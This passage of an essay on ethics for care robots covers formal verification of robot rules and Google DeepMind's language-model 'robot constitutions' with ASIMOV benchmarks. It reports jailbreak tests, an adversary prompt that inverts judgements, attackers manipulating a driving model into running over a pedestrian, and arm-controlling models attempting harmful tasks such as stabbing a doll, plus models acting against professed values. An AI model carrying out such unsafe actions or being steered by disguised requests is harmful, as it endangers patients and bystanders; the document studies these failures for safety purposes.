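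The computer scientists Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher have worked on similar guarantees for robots that choose between plans, and Winfield later joined them in work on verifiable ethical reasoning. Townsend and colleagues describe the 2016 framework by Dennis and colleagues as requiring the agent to choose an ethical plan "to the best of its beliefs". If a patient has hidden her heart tablet under the pillow and the robot believes she swallowed it, saying nothing is ethical as far as the robot can tell, so the guarantee still holds. In Baum and colleagues' terms, such a proof can show that an action is internally justified but not that it is externally justified.

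A proof also requires a precise statement of the property to be proved. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) treats it as an open question how to specify the properties that ethical reasoning should satisfy. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) makes precise, consistent and complete requirements a precondition of verification, and adds that it is very difficult to write down what people find obviously reasonable in a situation. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) translates rules of these kinds into classical logic but still calls for an ethical review of the whole system.

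De Sanctis and colleagues enforce their rules while the robot is running. Their software monitors the conditions, determines which obligations apply and overrides the robot's planned tasks with them. In 750 test cases with randomly chosen conditions, it produced the expected obligation every time, with an average delay of 76 milliseconds. The expected answers came from the same reading of the rules as the software, so a test would have counted as a success even if an awake patient at risk of hypoglycaemia got only a reminder. The experimenters also supplied the conditions directly, so the robot did not have to detect whether anyone was asleep. They demonstrated one of the nine rules on a real humanoid robot, without the rule's time limits.

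They also interviewed four experts about whether the rules were right, and revised them after each interview. One expert's suggestion led to a new rule for patients who complain of being tired. All four were academics in areas related to computer science who had published on SLEEC rules, so they were well qualified to judge how the rules were written, but it is less clear how well they could judge what a rehabilitation centre needs.

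Anyone who can edit the rules of a robot's ethical component can make the robot deceive or injure the people it should protect.

### What counts as harm?

Nearly every list of principles for care robots includes "do no harm." That principle is harder to prove about a robot than it looks, because a model checker needs a formula for harm, and harm is hard to define formally.

The same event can be a harm or part of good care. A finger prick hurts, but a diabetic patient needs it to measure her blood sugar. Waking her at night is usually unkind, but it is right when her insulin is due. Danger also depends on the person. A cup of hot tea that is safe next to an aide is risky next to a patient with a tremor, so a list of dangerous objects would not be enough. The robot would have to connect features of the scene with the weaknesses of the people in it. Some harms are not physical, such as a patient's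 distress at losing a companion robot she has grown fond of, or her embarrassment at being corrected in front of visitors.

Designers also have to decide which harms the robot is responsible for preventing. The medical principle of nonmaleficence is mainly about causing harm and is less strict about failing to prevent it. But a dressing robot that stops with the patient's arm in one sleeve and leaves her cold has harmed her by doing nothing, because it had taken on the task. A robot without arms can't be responsible for lifting a fallen patient, but it may be responsible for calling someone who can. These responsibilities depend on the robot and its job, and designers have to define them before anyone can prove that the robot meets them.

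SLEEC rules sensibly name particular harms instead of defining harm in general, but each condition then contains an unstated judgement about harm. For example, when the room is too warm for exercise, De Sanctis and colleagues' robot asks a patient who wants privacy whether it may leave the door open. The software defines "too warm" as 26 degrees Celsius or more. For a frail patient with a fever, 25 degrees may already be too warm, but a proof that the robot obeys the rule would still hold.

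## Do language models make written principles work in new situations?

The robot in the rehabilitation centre needed the figure of 26 degrees so that its software could evaluate "too warm". A large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text to continue and answer text, can work with the phrase without a number. A vision-language model also accepts images, so designers can give it the rule along with a picture of a flushed, feverish patient.

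In 2009, roboticists said they could not build Asimov's laws into a machine because the laws were in English. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, recall the remark to show how far things have moved. Their group at Google DeepMind writes a "robot constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language, and puts it at the start of the model's prompt, the input that the model responds to. A check then works like this:

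1. The software combines the constitution with a camera image, a short description of the situation and a proposed instruction.
2. It asks the model whether the instruction violates the constitution.
3. The model answers true or false, gives a reason, cites the rule concerned and suggests a better instruction.

In one example, a robot chef was told to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The model answered that this would break a rule on fire hazards and suggested turning the stove off first.

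The Andersons' principle could respond only to the duties that an ethicist had entered, and the governor only to its predicates. Anything that a sentence or picture can convey may affect a language model's answer. But nobody can read off how the model weighs one consideration against another, because it has no list of lower bounds, priority order or deontic forces, only a very large number of learned parameters.

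One of DeepMind's generated constitutions has 64 rules, including one to respect people's privacy. If a patient doesn't want her son to know that she is ill, nobody has to define a predicate for confidences, because a capable model can connect "he must not find out" with privacy. But other rules require the robot to put human safety first, to report concerns to "the appropriate personnel" and to obtain consent before acting. The model has to decide whether the son counts as appropriate personnel and what to do if the patient consents to nothing. It may well decide to call the nurse, but a reader can't derive that decision from the rules, whereas they could derive the robot's decision from the medication principle.

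### Rules from photographs and accidents

Sermanet and colleagues wanted rules that come from everyday situations, so they used other models to generate dangerous scenes. They started with harmless photographs from homes and offices, taken by robots or by people wearing cameras. A vision-language model proposed a dangerous change, such as adding a chainsaw to a table, and an image generator made the change. The vision-language model then wrote several contexts for the new picture, good and bad instructions for each, and rules to prevent the bad ones. One rule was never to point a running chainsaw at a living being. Picking up the chainsaw to cut a table leg is right for a demolition robot but wrong for a butler clearing the dining table, so the model had to use the context.

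Another program merged the rules into a constitution. It added a rule only if the list didn't already cover it and the new rule raised no ethical conflict.

The group also used injury reports from about 100 American hospital emergency departments. The model turned them into scenarios for test questions. In one, a school caretaker has just mopped a corridor and is about to leave without putting up warning signs. The same method can extract rules from these reports, but the robot constitutions in the published tests contain only rules from the images.

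The group automated a search for exceptions, somewhat like the SLEEC researchers' search for "unless" clauses. A model invents a situation in which a rule gives the wrong result, amends the rule to cover it, and repeats this until it finds no more. For instance, Asimov's First Law would stop a robot surgeon from cutting a patient open to save her life, so the amendment replaces the absolute ban on harm with a requirement to minimise it. Philosophers such as McDowell would expect this to go on for a long time. Ten rounds of amendment expanded one constitution of 128 rules from about 12,500 characters to 298,000, roughly the length of a short novel. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that no perfect constitution exists. They leave detecting conflicts between rules, which the SLEEC software does routinely, to future work.

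### What the constitutions added

In the resulting test, the ASIMOV benchmark, a model has to judge whether each of a set of instructions is undesirable. People voted on the answers, and the score is how often the model agrees with them. The group tested 339 constitutions and baselines on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024, using an ordinary prompt and an "adversary" prompt that told the model to swap good and bad but still obey any constitution it had.

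| Text given to the model | Characters | Agreement, ordinary prompt | Agreement, adversary prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constitution | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Three Laws, amended ten times | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% |
| Two lines titled "Good Person", amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 128 generated rules | 12,520 | 85.6% | 63.4% |
| The same 128 rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

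The group's headline figure of 84.3 per cent is the average for the longest constitution, which is novel-length, across the ordinary and adversary prompts. The average without a constitution is 58.6 per cent, but over nine tenths of the improvement occurs under the adversary prompt. Under the ordinary prompt, the longest constitution raised agreement by 4 points, slightly less than two amended lines did. The comparison also slightly favours the constitutions, because the model without one had to judge whether an instruction was desirable, which is a vaguer question than whether it breaks a rule.

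A detailed constitution mainly protects against a model's own judgement going wrong. It adds much less when the model's judgement is already good, and amending it can make things worse, as it did with Asimov's laws.

The injury questions give better evidence of generalisation than the image questions. Six rules generated from images, none of them from an injury report, raised the model's agreement with people on the injury questions from 89.7 to 94.7 per cent. The test set has only 319 instructions, so the gain is at most sixteen answers. For the image questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the contexts, the instructions and the rules before it took the test, so any danger it could not generate would be missing from both the rules and the test.

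The group also connected the model to a video call, where it checked instructions against a constitution in real time. It correctly allowed someone to cut a banana with a knife and correctly objected when a hand replaced the banana. Another time it objected to cutting the banana, citing a rule about fragile items, and it objected to cutting an egg because an egg is a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues consider the objection to cutting the banana a failure of common sense, and the egg a moral question on which people disagree. Older designs would not make the banana mistake, because no programmer would have listed a banana as fragile.

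### The tests since then

DeepMind has extended the benchmark several times. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduced a second version with text, image and video parts, based on injury reports and the operating limits of robots. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots after deployment, summarises its results as three gaps. Models understand danger better in text than in video, none reasons adequately about the limits of a particular robot's body, and the smaller models that fit on a robot do worse than the large ones in data centres. All three gaps matter for a care robot, which has to notice in time that the patient in front of it cannot hold a cup.

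In July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) added a test called ASIMOV-Agentic. The test is for a robot that runs on two models, one that reasons about the task and one that produces the movements. It measures whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe actions and asks a person when it is uncertain.

The latest addition, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, contains requests that disguise an unsafe action as a harmless one. It came with the model that Parada (2026) announced in November in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*. According to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026), Gemini 4 Argon, the language model that supervises the robot's decisions, resisted 99.5 per cent of these requests, compared with 82 per cent for the earlier Gemini Robotics ER 2. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* gives 98.8 and 73.5 per cent. Infobae also reports that a method for reviewing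 the robot's reasoning while it moves increased safe completion of tasks by 33 per cent with obstacles nearby and by 43 per cent with people nearby.

This is a large improvement in about eighteen months, but only in recognising danger and deception. A patient who refuses her tablet isn't trying to trick anyone, and leaving her alone and calling the nurse are both physically safe.

Recognising a danger also doesn't guarantee that a model will refuse to cause it. In September 2026 the testing company Robocurve connected language models to two real robot arms and asked them to do dangerous things, without trying to trick them. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* describes the five tasks: stabbing a baby doll, heating a can of compressed air on a burner, pushing a screwdriver into a toaster, putting a power bank in water, and mixing bleach with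 ammonia. Claude Fable 5.1 refused the doll task in all 20 trials, but Fable and GPT-6 Astra together attempted the other four tasks in 158 of 160 trials.

Robocurve's co-founder Jay Chooi told Leong (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Stabbed A Doll 17 Times*, that such models consistently refuse harmful requests in a chat window. If so, their ability to recognise harmful requests doesn't reliably carry over when they control an arm. The doll task was the only one with a violent verb and the only one with a human-looking target, so the test can't show which of the two Fable responded to. Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii* reports that robots in Robocurve's research exceeded the accepted level of risk in 27 per cent of tests, and in 88 per cent when the researchers blurred the images.

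### The same text, different models

Most of a care robot's moral problems are closer to medical ethics than to questions about knives and toasters. *MedConstBench* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten publicly downloadable models on 400 clinical dilemmas and 400 more general questions on medical ethics. Each model answered under four conditions: no ethical text, the American Medical Association's principles, the World Health Organization's guidance on AI for health, and a short prompt built around "first, do no harm". The other nine models graded each answer from 0 to 2 on each of Beauchamp and Childress's four principles. Their combined grades agreed with those of human graders almost as well as the human graders agreed with each other.

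The WHO text gave the best overall score on the dilemmas for eight of the ten models. It raised the score of one small model, MiMo-7B, from 1.52 to 1.71, but cut that of another, Llama-3-8B, from 1.57 to 1.25. Because the same text can raise one model's score and lower another's, a hospital can't approve a text once and install it on any robot, although Sermanet and colleagues argue that a shared constitution gives different models a common standard of behaviour. Yang and colleagues propose testing each text on each model and rejecting any that lowers the score on a principle by more than a small margin. About 30 questions were enough to pick the best text roughly 90 per cent of the time.

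The "do no harm" prompt lowered the autonomy score in eight of the ten models. This effect appeared only after thousands of answers had been graded, whereas a reader could find the clause that caused a similar bias in GenEth's medication principle.

These scores mostly measure whether an answer considers the right things and argues for them well, and are a weaker measure of which way the model would decide. They also depend on the test. Yang and colleagues found that models were strongest on beneficence, even without any ethical text. In *PrinciplismQA* (2025), most models did best on autonomy and justice and struggled with beneficence, particularly in practical cases, though training on medical material helped.

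### Firm answers to divided questions

In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) studied decisions instead of essays. They wrote 50 cases with two medically reasonable options each, such as holding a psychiatric patient against his will or discharging him, and had two physicians review each case. Twelve models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.2, decided every case ten times, and 25 American physicians decided each case once.

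In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option had the support of more than 70 per cent of the physicians. A typical model, by contrast, gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82 per cent of the cases, and it was no less consistent where the physicians were split. When the researchers stopped requiring a choice, the models still recommended one of the options about 99 per cent of the time.

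This consistency lets nurses learn what to expect from a robot on their ward. But designers can't rely on varying answers as the signal to call a nurse, because the answers will hardly vary in the cases where people disagree most. The same problem may affect the confidence score that Sermanet and colleagues calculate from the probability of the model's "true" or "false", which could flag a blurred picture but miss a contested question.

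The researchers also rewrote the cases for three of the models. When they changed up to every word in the morally important sentences but kept the meaning, fewer than 9 per cent of decisions flipped, compared with 3 per cent when they asked again without changes. When they reversed the ethical content of those sentences, 23 per cent flipped. The three older designs were never tested this way, by changing a moral fact to see whether the verdict changes. The models passed this test in part, since they responded much more to meaning than to wording. More than three quarters of the decisions stayed the same after a reversal, though other facts in a case may still have favoured the same option.

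### Does the stated reason produce the verdict?

A model's explanation may not show how it reached its choice, even though it reads like a reason. In Chandak and colleagues' cases, the explanations mentioned on average 86 per cent of the principles at stake, counting both sides equally, and spent more words on the side the model chose. A careful doctor might write the same way, but so might a model that settled on an answer first and then produced a balanced paragraph to go with it. Chandak and colleagues cite earlier work in which models acted against the values they had professed, and they leave open whether anything inside a model corresponds to the four principles and affects its decisions.

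The researchers therefore had to estimate from the models' choices how much weight each principle carried. They recorded whether each option promotes, violates or leaves untouched each principle, which gives a difference between options from -2 to +2 per principle, much like the Andersons' duty differentials. GenEth uses such numbers to make the decision, whereas the researchers used them to fit weights to choices the models had already made. In four of the twelve models, autonomy received only 6 to 13 per cent of the estimated weight, compared with 44 per cent for the physicians as a group. A robot based on one of those four might be quick to override a refusal.

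The estimate is rough. When other physicians relabelled the options, the full ranking of principles stayed the same for only two of the twelve models, although the comparison with the physicians was more stable. The method also assumes that each principle has the same weight in every case, which the verdicts behind MedEthEx contradict. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how a model's priorities change with the circumstances, which holists about reasons would most want to know.

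### A second model as governor

One response is to have something else check the actions a language model proposes. Sermanet and colleagues sketch a "safety brain", a separate, protected module that compares every instruction with a constitution before it reaches the robot's body, the same position Arkin's governor occupied. They did not build the whole system, but they tested the check on seven driving commands from an earlier study, in which attackers had manipulated a language model into ordering actions such as running over a pedestrian. A second model caught five of the seven without a constitution. It caught all seven with one of the amended constitutions, but it also caught all seven without one when the prompt told it to reason step by step and reminded it that the situation was real. Seven cases are too few to show what the written rules contributed.

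This arrangement makes verdicts partly traceable, as they are in the governor. The checker cites a numbered rule, so a person can look up the rule on fragile items, see that the model misapplied it to a banana and add an exception. In the governor, however, the rule's condition produced the verdict, and the same evidence would always produce the same verdict. In the safety brain, a model writes both the verdict and the citation, and the cited rule may not be the reason for the verdict. Adding an exception for bananas could also change other verdicts, so the designers would have to rerun all their tests.

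The alternative is to use explicit rules for the decision and a language model for the rest of the work. Jahn and colleagues' therapy assistant works this way, and anyone can trace how it ranks reasons. But a person or a program must still translate a conversation into facts such as "this is private" or "she is delirious". If a language model does this, it makes the kind of judgement that Arkin's group made when it classed a cemetery as a cultural landmark, but on the spot and without review. The designers can log each judgement in plain words, which makes mistakes easier to find than in a model that goes straight from the picture to the verdict.

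*ARC* argues that benchmarks such as ASIMOV-Agentic are necessary but not enough, because they test a model's behaviour and don't settle what a particular robot may do at a particular site. A rule about what a robot may do at a site is easy to check without a language model. For example, a hospital can block the robot from dispensing drugs at all, whatever the model concludes about a patient in pain. Google DeepMind also relies on several layers of protection, which its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the next slice should cover.

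### A known gap or an unpredictable error

Supporters of the approach can point to the cases of the patient's secret and the delirious patient's refusal, where the older designs failed or were right only by luck. A language model can take account of a feature that nobody listed in advance, and it can count the same fact for an action in one context and against it in another. In both respects it improves on the older designs, and the steady rise in ASIMOV scores suggests that the advance will grow.

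Critics can reply that gaps in the older systems were at least visible. A nurse who reads the governor's rules can see that they omit confidentiality and keep the robot away from confidential conversations, but nobody reading a constitution could have foreseen the banana, or that WHO guidance would make one model worse. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in AI systems with bodies, concludes that general common sense is not enough for specialised settings and that designers need to add knowledge of the field.

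The gaps in older systems are visible only to someone who already has the missing feature in mind, and nobody had the patient's secret in mind, which weakens the critics' point. The point is stronger when applied to what happens after a mistake. If the governor reveals the secret to the son, the hospital adds a rule and that mistake stops. If a language model reveals it, the hospital can add a sentence to the constitution, but it can find out whether the sentence works only by testing that model again with many patients, sons and ways of asking for secrecy.
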